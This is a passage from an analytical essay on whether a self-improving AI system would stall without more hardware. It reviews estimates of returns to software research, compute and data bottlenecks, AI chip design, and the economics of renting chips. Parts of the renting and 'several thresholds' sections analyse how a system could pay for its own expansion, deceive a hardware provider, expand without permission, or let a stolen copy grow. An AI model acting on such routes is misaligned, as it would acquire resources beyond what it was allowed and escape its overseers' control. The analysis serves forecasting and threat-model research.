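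In Tadepalli's baseline, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07. The returns to capability are 3.45. Both returns exceed one in 49% of simulations that allow for uncertainty in the data, though Tadepalli cautions against reading this as a probability. The speed of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined.

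| Source | What it covers | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | AI software, compute growing | – | 1–4 |
| Forethought | AI software, compute fixed | – | 0.5–2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI researchers | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the second row tries to correct for fixed hardware. Tadepalli holds hardware fixed in the model but takes the inputs from years when hardware was growing, and leaves out the computing power that research uses for experiments and training. The 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues does not isolate improvement on fixed hardware either, because its feedback loops include hardware research and investment in new machines.

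Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a different measure, Epoch AI's index of general AI capability. They calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since companies introduced coding agents, and that the figure is rising. AI progress therefore still seems to depend on growing inputs from outside, including hardware. The estimate does not show how far software could improve without that growth.

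### The compute-bottleneck objection

Eth and Davidson's method treats researchers' labour as the only input to research, but AI research also needs computers for experiments. A million brilliant researchers sharing one small computer would spend most of their time waiting to use it. If labour cannot replace experiments, adding AI researchers on fixed hardware soon stops helping.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure this in AI companies. They start from an equation for the quality of algorithms, $A$:

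$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

$K$ is the compute available for experiments, $L$ is research labour, and $\theta$ sets the overall pace. The exponent $\phi$ is $1-\beta$ in the earlier notation. Labour includes people and copies of an AI that can fully replace them, so better algorithms increase $L$ by letting the same machines run more copies. The function $F$ combines compute and labour into a single amount of research effort:

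$$F(K,L) = \left[\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on compute, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. At $\sigma = 0$, research needs compute and labour in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. When $\sigma$ is above one, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. With compute fixed, the condition for an explosion depends on $\sigma$.

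| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | $\phi + \lambda > 1$ |
| Exactly 1 | $\phi + (1-\gamma)\lambda > 1$ |
| Below 1 | $\phi > 1$ |

The condition in the top row is equivalent to returns to research above one, so Eth and Davidson's main calculation applies only if labour and compute replace each other easily. The condition in the bottom row is far stricter because it requires each discovery to make later ones so much easier that a fixed human staff could cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

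When $\sigma$ is below one, there is a limit to how much extra labour can speed up research. If compute and labour have equal weight and start out equal, the greatest possible speed-up in research effort is

$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

This limit is 2 when $\sigma$ is 0.5, 32 when it is 0.83, and 512 when it is 0.9. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson discusses the middle case, a figure economists might choose, which implies that even unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. He also quotes Epoch AI admitting that it knew of no good estimate of the key number. The limit is so sensitive to $\sigma$ that a small error in estimating $\sigma$ could make a severe bottleneck look mild.

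Like Thorstad's bottleneck, this limit restricts how fast software can improve but does not set a ceiling on it. If $\phi$ is 0, $\lambda$ is 1, and people alone would add one unit a year to an initial efficiency of 1, then research running 32 times as fast would raise efficiency to 33 after one year and 321 after ten. Even at $\sigma = 0$, where extra labour is useless, the existing experiments would keep producing improvements at their old pace.

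### Whitfill and Wu's two results

Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from how companies responded to prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages and a company buys much more compute per employee, compute and employees are probably good substitutes. If the company keeps roughly the same mix, they are probably complements, meaning each is of little use without the other. The study covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each describe one company in one year.

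With raw compute as the input, the estimate of $\sigma$ is 2.58. At that value, if the price of compute halved relative to wages, a company would use about six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate, AI labour could replace scarce compute, and a software intelligence explosion is possible if returns to research are high enough.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a different input, the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. They calculated it by dividing the company's research compute by the compute it uses to train its leading model. They chose this input because useful experiments may have to grow as leading models do, since a trick that works on a tiny model may fail on a huge one. With this input, the estimate of $\sigma$ is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is close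 to zero, extra AI researchers would add almost nothing without more experiments.

Both results come from the same events. Over the decade, computing got much cheaper and companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But their leading training runs grew faster than the price of computing fell. If chips became ten times cheaper while the leading training run became a hundred times larger, an experiment of a given size would cost a tenth as much, but an experiment at the frontier would cost ten times as much. Companies kept paying for these increasingly expensive frontier experiments instead of replacing them with staff, which looks like complementarity.

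The data are too weak to settle which reading is right. Headcounts include sales and operations staff as well as researchers, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. The research compute figures are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on a single report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of research and development compute and final training runs used only 10%.

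A wrong ratio would do little harm if it was constant, because the regression would absorb the error, but a ratio that changed over time could invalidate the results. The near-frontier estimate is especially vulnerable to this problem. A fixed ratio means that, in Whitfill and Wu's data, the number of experiments each company could run never changed, even though they were trying to estimate how companies traded labour against that input.

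They also repeated the analysis in several ways.

| Data or method | $\sigma$ with raw compute | $\sigma$ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method of pricing compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

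Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but changing how they priced compute moved the estimate below one, to 0.89, which turns substitutes into mild complements. The uncertainty around that estimate includes one. The near-frontier column stays close to zero in most rows, but those rows all rely on the same doubtful assumption about research compute.

### Replies to the objection

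Eth and Davidson accept that a shortage of experiments would slow progress, but they list several ways around it. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed set of computers can run more of them. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully, catch bugs before running them and stop a run as soon as the result was clear. They might also work on things that need little compute, such as improving the tools and instructions that surround a finished model.

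The first of these replies can be put in terms of Whitfill and Wu's equation. If doubling the quality of algorithms doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, neither input limits the other, and $\sigma$ stops mattering. An explosion then requires only that returns to research exceed one. But if useful experiments must be close to the size of the leading model, a better algorithm makes the experiments and the final training run more efficient in the same proportion. The company then has a better model but can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. It could run more by keeping its leading model small, but it would give up some of the intelligence the better algorithm made possible.

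The dispute therefore depends largely on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of its 2023 model GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of the compute. Whitfill and Wu's model includes the benefit of such extrapolation but treats it as fixed. If AI researchers learned to draw the same conclusions from experiments a tenth of the size, the same hardware would support ten times as many. Chan and colleagues consider the question open, because small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scales.

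The objection is weaker if hardware is strictly fixed. Near-frontier experiments needed more compute between 2014 and 2024 because companies kept buying more of it for their leading models. A system that cannot expand its hardware cannot enlarge its training runs indefinitely, so the compute needed for a near-frontier experiment would eventually stop rising. The number of experiments per year would then stay constant, making slow progress more likely than a stall.

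### Falling costs

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). If all of that decline came from software, a fixed set of computers could do 13 times as much of the same work after one year and 169 times after two.

Much of the fall in prices may not come from software, because prices also fall when chips improve or sellers accept smaller profits. If each of these cut prices by a factor of 1.5 in a year, software would account for the remaining factor of about six. Tadepalli cites an estimate, based on the prices of openly available models, that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year after allowing for better hardware. Companies also train small, cheap models on the output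 of their largest ones, so some of the saving depends on large training runs whose cost is not included in the small model's price.

Estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient vary too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of 3-fold a year for basic training, and estimates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year for the whole development process. They also cite a finding that basic training became 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. Over five years at those rates, training would become about 8 times as efficient for small models and about 98 times for the largest. The difference supports Eth and Davidson's suspicion that growing hardware made some of the past software gains possible.

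A system that reaches the same score at a lower cost has become cheaper to use for familiar work, but it can't necessarily do the harder work that expanding its own hardware may require.

### Performance on research tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. It reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. These models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

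According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. But OpenAI found that GPT-6 could not solve some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

These results largely answer the old objection that a program can't program well enough to improve itself, which was EURISKO's problem. They are much weaker evidence about progress on fixed hardware, because each new model had more computing power behind it than the last. Tadepalli uses an estimate that software accounts for about 46% of the growth in task length. If that share still holds, the 3.6-month doubling time would lengthen to about eight months on fixed hardware. Growth would still be fast, but METR's trend does not show how long that pace could last.

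### Data as the bottleneck

Some researchers expect AI to run short of data before compute. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can get around this by producing their own attempts and learning from the ones a computer can check. This is harder for work with no quick test of success.

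Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (July 2026) describes a disagreement between Davidson and Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher. Davidson expects AI to find a learning method that needs far less data, because human learning shows that one exists. A teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's driverless cars needed. Once an AI had learned how to learn in one digital field, it could master others quickly and might need only a little real-world data to confirm its skill.

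Reed replies that much of the necessary data does not exist yet. AI research involves skills such as judging which ideas are promising, coordinating many projects and running enormous computer clusters, and much of the knowledge behind them is in people's heads. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, collecting enough data would take months, and the first attempt to train on it would fail. Such delays could stretch an intelligence explosion over several more years. The head of a company that builds training exercises for AI developers told Transformer that a shortage of human experts limits how fast the company can make good exercises.

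Reed's argument is mainly about delay, but a data shortage could permanently limit how far a system improves if it could not collect new data. More chips would then help only if the system could use them to produce data, for example by running simulations.

A data shortage would also affect some abilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad abilities needed in the rest of the economy, and show that the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones. A system might therefore keep making its own code more efficient while learning almost nothing about how to run a chip factory. If it has to make its own chips, it is limited by how far its manufacturing skill can improve, which could be very little even if its programming skill can improve a great deal.

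### Friction and growth spurts

Nathan Lambert expects self-improvement to continue, but with progress closer to linear than exponential. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he accepts that models will become central to their own development, but argues that an explosion would also require each model to bring bigger improvements than the last, with no added friction. In practice, he writes, adding more agents and compute to a problem produces more waste and repetition.

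Linear progress has no ceiling, so Lambert's forecast would mean a stall only if the threshold were very high or the gains very small. He offers a judgement about friction but does not measure it. METR's later results show rapid exponential growth, but companies were adding compute throughout, so the results do not refute him on fixed hardware.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a friction that could put a ceiling on improvement. It resembles Thorstad's example of an algorithm with a part that nobody can speed up. If a model needs two processes that each use half its compute, and AI can improve only one of them, the model cannot become more than twice as efficient until someone improves the other. They call the result a growth spurt, because progress may accelerate for a while before flattening.

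Some components also have little room to improve. If the code that runs a model's calculations already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. AI is likely to make the fastest early progress where it can check results easily, so a system's first gains may come disproportionately from components that can't improve much further. Extrapolating from those gains would then overestimate how far the system can improve.

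### Guesses at the ceiling

The most explicit figure comes from a later Forethought study by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. They assume that after AI can fully automate AI research, software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before it approached effective limits. They compare this to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year from better software and more hardware combined. The range is an input to their simulations, so the simulations provide no evidence for it.

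Eth and Davidson give two reasons to expect a high ceiling. First, humans are probably just the first species intelligent enough to do science, and there is no sign that they are near the limit of what is possible. Second, the first AI that can automate AI research will probably have been trained with orders of magnitude more compute than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that its training will be very inefficient. Like the earlier arguments from the brain, this comparison shows that a much better method exists, but not that a system could find it on the machines it has.

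Past progress gives a firmer lower bound on the room for improvement, but only for obsolete systems. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match the basic performance of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026. The training methods of 2019 therefore used at least 700 times as much compute as that task required. If today's methods are similarly inefficient, a system on fixed hardware could still improve a great deal. But researchers found those gains using ever more computing power, and nobody knows how many of them a team confined to the computers of 2019 would have found.

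Separating the two would require deliberately holding hardware fixed. Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure how well labour can replace compute. A more direct test would be to give AI researchers a fixed set of computers for a year and record whether they kept making improvements. If they stopped, giving them more computers would show whether limited hardware had been the cause.

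## How capable a system must be to obtain more hardware

The hardware threshold is easier to study than the software ceiling because people already obtain hardware in several ways, which shows what each one takes. The easiest way is to rent or buy existing chips. Designing better chips for existing factories is harder, inventing new ways to make chips is harder still, and running the factories requires the widest range of abilities.

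Forethought's chip-technology loop covers research and design at companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (the machines that print chips' circuits), and has a lag of many months. The chip-production loop covers the physical work from mining materials to running factories, and has a lag of years. Neither loop includes renting hardware, which takes only as long as finding a provider and paying.

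### Renting and buying existing chips

A system can lawfully pay for its own growth if an hour's work on a chip earns more than an hour's rent. In late November 2026 the B300, one of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips, rented for $7.19 an hour, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Suppose a system pays each month's rent in advance and its customers pay at the end of the month. Renting one chip for 30 days costs $5,177. If the work earns $8 an hour, the system finishes the month with $5,760, enough to rent 11% more hardware the next month.

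| Earnings per chip-hour | Change in affordable hardware each month | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| $7 | −2.6% | Never |
| $8 | +11% | 6.5 months |
| $10 | +39% | 2.1 months |
| $15 | +109% | About a month |

A self-improving system also needs time for research. If $p$ is the rent, $f$ is the share of chip time that goes to paid work, and $v$ is what each paid hour earns, the system can grow when

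$$v > \frac{p}{f}$$

A system that spends half its time on research must therefore earn more than $14.38 for each paid hour.

A system below the break-even point can still expand somewhat if its owners already pay for the original machines. Suppose they provide 1,000 chips and the system earns $5 an hour on each, which is less than the rent of an extra chip. The total of $5,000 an hour would still rent about 695 more chips purely for research. If the extra chips also earned $5 an hour, the system could rent about 2,280 of them, and its hardware would level off at 3.3 times the original amount. A system above the break-even point would keep expanding until it ran short of customers or chips.

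How intelligent a system must be to break even depends on how many chips it needs. The H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022, rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), though the median advertised rate was $3.53. By Cannell's figures, a human-level mind would need the memory of about a hundred such chips, which would cost $274 an hour, more than most professionals earn. But a hundred chips also have enough raw speed for ten such minds. If one mind could use all of that speed, it would work ten times as fast as a human, and each human hour's worth of work would cost about $27, which is less than plenty of skilled work sells for.

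Existing models already seem capable enough to obtain more hardware. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing costs were 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The company therefore took in about $1.72 for every dollar it spent on computing, even though much of that computing went to research. Anthropic also had salespeople, engineers and a well-known name, so a model working alone would presumably earn less. Still, the ratio suggests that models no longer need to become much more capable to find work that earns more than the cost of renting their hardware.

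A system may need far less capability to rent hardware than to design chips, because it can sell whatever it does well and use the income to rent hardware it could never design. A translation agency can rent a data centre even if nobody on its staff knows how a transistor works. A chip designer needs a particular set of abilities, strong enough to produce better designs than the best already on sale. Uneven abilities therefore make a stall more likely when a system relies on designing chips, but they hardly matter if it has one marketable skill and can rent.

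Changes in rent can move the threshold without any change in the system. A B300 cost $4.55 an hour to rent in November 2025, so a system earning $6 an hour could have paid for its own growth then, but not in November 2026, after rents had risen. Sometimes there are no chips to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in early 2026 chips of every type were sold out for immediate hire, and customers who had them would not give them up despite higher prices. Anthropic did buy $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* notes that this cost significantly more than its long-term agreements.

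How easily a system can rent hardware also depends on how many chips it needs together. According to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*, contract prices for the B300 fell 10% in November, but Elon Musk said that only blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper and that large blocks of well-connected chips were becoming much more expensive. Small, scattered blocks are good enough for running extra copies of a model, but training a larger model usually takes thousands of chips that exchange data quickly. A system might therefore find it much easier to rent hardware to run more copies of itself than to rent what it needs to become more intelligent.

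Buying lowers the break-even point but requires savings. A B300 costs roughly $40,000, about the same as renting one for under eight months. Spread over three years of continuous use, the purchase price comes to about $1.52 an hour, excluding electricity, networking and a building. A system with enough money and somewhere to put the chips could therefore expand even if its work earned much less per hour than a renter would need.

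Permission is the more serious obstacle. In November the US government said that shipments of advanced chips to four countries in South-east Asia would need its approval, and that it would restrict data centres from giving Chinese firms remote access to chips they are not allowed to buy. Data centres in the region lost expected Chinese customers and looked for American ones, which helped to push rents down. The policy therefore cut off some customers and lowered prices for others, regardless of how capable they were. An AI system is in a weaker position than any of these customers because it cannot sign a contract in its own name, so it needs a person or company to act for it unless it deceives the provider.

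### Designing better chips

Forethought argues that AI will probably automate chip design later than software because much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to apprentices and never reaches AI companies as training data. The tasks are also more varied, and many experiments have to take place in the physical world. The results so far are consistent with this order, though in about five years AI has gone from arranging parts of a chip to designing whole simple processors.

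In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described a system that learned to place the large blocks of a chip, such as its memories, so that the wires between them would be short and uncongested. In under six hours, it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers, who could take months. Google used the system's layouts in its own AI chips. People had already decided what the chips would do and designed the blocks, and other software placed the millions of smaller components.

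In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Google's method as closely as they could and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, an optimisation technique from the 1980s, often did better. They also found that Google's code used rough positions from a commercial tool. Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and Kahng's team had left out the system's practice on earlier chips and given it far less computing power, and that removing the rough positions did not make its results worse. Google's chips show that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not whether older software would have done as well. If it would have, the AI saved engineers some time but did not lead to better hardware.

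AlphaEvolve, an agent that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs and keeps the changes that score well. It removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future Google AI chip, and engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked. However, the standard design software used later in the process found the same saving independently, so the finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve.

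In 2026 AI agents began to design complete processors. The start-up Verkor gave a 219-word specification to its agent, which produced a full layout for a processor called VerCore in twelve hours. Nobody had manufactured the chip, but Kundu reports in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that it is about as fast as a cheap Intel chip from 2011. The agent worked with a public set of processor instructions, an existing simulator and an academic kit that imitates a modern manufacturing process.

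Architect Labs, another start-up, announced an AI accelerator called Redwood in August. Two people wrote the specification. The company's AI system then designed and verified the chip, along with the software to run AI models on it, in under two weeks. Redwood runs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire to imitate other chips. Architect Labs compares it with Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for robots and similar devices, which is much easier to match than the chips in data centres.

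Frostbite followed in November, and this time agents devised a new architecture as well as the details. In tests before manufacture, it did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional processor core (Downing, *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, 2026). People chose the 25 programs that defined what the chip should be good at and let the agents use ten of them to tune the design (TechSpot, *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient*, 2026). On the other fifteen, the advantage fell to 3.83 times. Some of the gain therefore came from fitting the design to those ten programs, but most of it carried over to programs the agents had not used.

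| Result | What AI did | What people did | What existing tools supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's layouts (2021) | Placed the large blocks | Designed the chip and its blocks | Placement of the small components |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Simplified one circuit | Designed the chip and checked the change | The same saving, found independently |
| VerCore (2026) | Designed and tested a simple processor | Wrote a 219-word specification | Instruction set, simulator and design kit |
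| Redwood (2026) | Designed and verified an AI accelerator and its software | Wrote the specification | A rewirable chip to run it on |
| Frostbite (2026) | Devised and tuned a new architecture | Chose the goals and test programs | – |

Relying on existing tools is a minor weakness, since human designers do the same, but relying on people to decide what to build is a bigger one. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* says that human engineers still make the fundamental decisions about what a chip does and how it works, and concludes that machines probably can't yet design machines. Frostbite has moved some of those decisions to AI. But none of the three processors from 2026 competes with the chips that train leading models, and by Yudkowsky's 1998 standard, a chip slower than those already on sale does not count as hardware expansion.

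A system's ability to improve on the best chips would be extremely valuable. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output in 2026 to equal about 23 million H100s. A design change that made those chips 20% faster would add the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s a year. OpenAI's data centres have the equivalent of about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

The extra computing power would belong to whoever bought the chips. To use any of it, the system would have to sell or license its design, or pay a factory to make the chips, and then wait many months for them. Designing chips can therefore improve hardware or earn money for it, but the system would still have to obtain the chips, which it could not do without access to a factory, a market or a sympathetic owner.

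Once a system can do this work and use the chips, it has a lot of room to expand further. Forethought estimates that better technology could make chips of the current kind about a hundred times as good, and that approaching a basic physical limit on energy use could raise this to about a millionfold. In the past, each doubling of hardware research effort produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar, though part of that effort was physical work that an AI designer could not do by thinking. Forethought gives about a 65% chance that the chip-technology loop alone could sustain accelerating progress.

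### Inventing new manufacturing methods

Forethought puts manufacturing research in the same loop as chip design, but intelligence may not be what limits progress in manufacturing. A designer can test a circuit in a simulator in hours, while an engineer who changes how a factory prints transistors has to process real silicon. An advanced wafer (the disc from which a factory cuts chips) takes around three months to go through hundreds of steps.

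Suppose a new method needs twenty rounds of tests, each of which takes three months and depends on the results of the one before. The work takes five years, however quickly the engineers think between rounds. If a more intelligent system learned enough from each test to need only ten rounds, it would finish in two and a half years. Good simulations could reduce the number further. Once only necessary tests remain, more intelligence cannot shorten the work unless it finds a faster way to process silicon.

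Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns using light of a very short wavelength, shows how long it can take to develop new chipmaking equipment. ASML delivered its first experimental machines to research centres in 2006, and chipmakers did not use the technology in mass production until 2019. Thousands of highly skilled people worked on it during those thirteen years. They needed a powerful enough light source, nearly perfect mirrors, and new materials and suppliers, and they could not get all of these through reasoning alone.

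### Building and running the factories

Even a company that already knows how to make a chip has to wait for a factory to be built. TSMC started building its first factory in Arizona in April 2021 and began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years later. The factory used a process that TSMC was already running in Taiwan. TSMC builds much faster at home, so some of the delay came from permits, unfamiliar contractors and a shortage of trained workers. A very capable organiser might avoid part of that delay.

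ASML is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make advanced chips. It sold 44 of them in 2024, and customers typically wait a year or more for delivery. To double the world's supply of advanced chips, a system would first have to persuade ASML and its suppliers to expand, or build a replacement for a machine with more than a hundred thousand parts.

Fully automating the chip-production loop would also require robots that could do everything from mining to maintenance. Forethought expects this loop to be automated last because the work is so varied and robotics has advanced relatively slowly. Once robots could build all the necessary equipment, including more robots, doubling their number would double their output. Forethought therefore gives this loop an 80% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, a higher chance than it gives the chip-technology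 loop.

A strong feedback loop can still be slow. If each factory took three years to bring about another like it, hardware would grow tenfold in a decade. That is much faster than the world economy grows, but very slow compared with software that improves every few weeks.

A system that can hire people does not need robots. The factories of 2026 run on human labour, and their owners need money, land, electricity and permits far more than superhuman intelligence. A system with willing workers may even need less capability to run factories than to invent better ones. The sceptic on LessWrong pointed out, though, that designing a factory is much easier than building it.

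### Huawei's data centre as a test case

China offers a rough test of what intelligence can do without access to the best equipment. It has many skilled engineers, a rich government and abundant electricity, but US export controls restrict its access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, examines one of the country's largest AI data centres, which Huawei built in Inner Mongolia.

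Cottier and Bye used satellite photographs to count and measure the cooling units on each building at Horinger, and from these estimated how much power the computers inside could use. They combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales and concluded that the site had about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model in operation. Together these chips have about as much computing capacity as 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about fourteen times the capacity of Horinger.

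Less efficient chips explain part of the gap. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing for the same electricity. With chips that efficient and the same power supply, Horinger would have about 18% of Colossus 2's capacity. The rest of the gap comes from the site's smaller scale. The comparison may also overstate Huawei's usable capacity, because Chinese chips depend on software that Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as unstable and poorly documented, which makes the chips harder to use fully.

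The 7% figure is a poor measure of China as a whole because Horinger had only about 11% of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold. All 907,000 of those chips in one place would have had about three-fifths of Colossus 2's capacity. But many of them contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies, which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in. Annual production is a better guide to what China can add, and the gap there is wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's.

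The immediate shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Chinese manufacturers are learning to make it, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. By then Nvidia will also get about nine times as much computing as Huawei from each unit of memory. Multiplied together, these gaps mean that if Huawei relied on Chinese memory, its output would still be only about 1% of Nvidia's. A self-improving system could likewise solve one hardware problem and still be held back by the next.

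Huawei's engineers have found ways around some of the restrictions. They connect 384 chips into one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and plan to stack layers of circuits to make up for their less precise manufacturing. The first AI chip to use this technique is due in 2030. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Intelligence can thus make up for a lack of permission, but it takes a very large group of human experts many years.

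The test is limited because Chinese engineers are no more intelligent than their competitors. A system far more intelligent than people might find in months what people need a decade to find, but it would still have to build and test the machines. Even data centres, which are much simpler than chip factories, take time to build. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, the first building was running by June 2025, and the average time from starting a building to operating it is about two years.

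### Several thresholds

There are several hardware thresholds, and only the one for chip design depends mainly on intelligence.

| Route | Ability needed | Other requirements | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Any work worth more than the rent | Spare chips and a willing provider | Days, if chips are available |
| Designing chips | Better designs than the leading companies have | Money and access to factories | Many months |
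| Inventing manufacturing methods | New physics and engineering | Laboratories, machines and test production | Years |
| Running factories | Broad organising skill, with workers or capable robots | Land, power, materials and machines | Years |

Whether a system stalls depends on how capable it must be to use the easiest way of obtaining hardware still open to it. If people stop it from renting or buying chips, the required capability rises to a level that no existing system has reached, and a system that was about to expand its hardware could stall even though the system itself has not changed.

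Intelligence can partly make up for a lack of money, permission or time. A capable system can earn money, and it may be able to persuade people to let it expand or find a way to expand without their permission. It has the least control over how long expansion takes, but a long wait for a factory only delays expansion, while a lack of money or permission can prevent it.

Even an open market can supply only so much hardware. A system with 10,000 H100s could double its hardware about eleven times before it needed more than Nvidia's entire output for 2026. One that started with OpenAI's 1.7 million could double fewer than four times. Long before either reached that point, its own demand would raise rents and make further expansion harder to afford. The systems with the most hardware will therefore be the first to need better chips or new factories. A small system, such as a stolen copy on a few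 machines, could grow for a long time if it could only earn money and find someone willing to rent to it.
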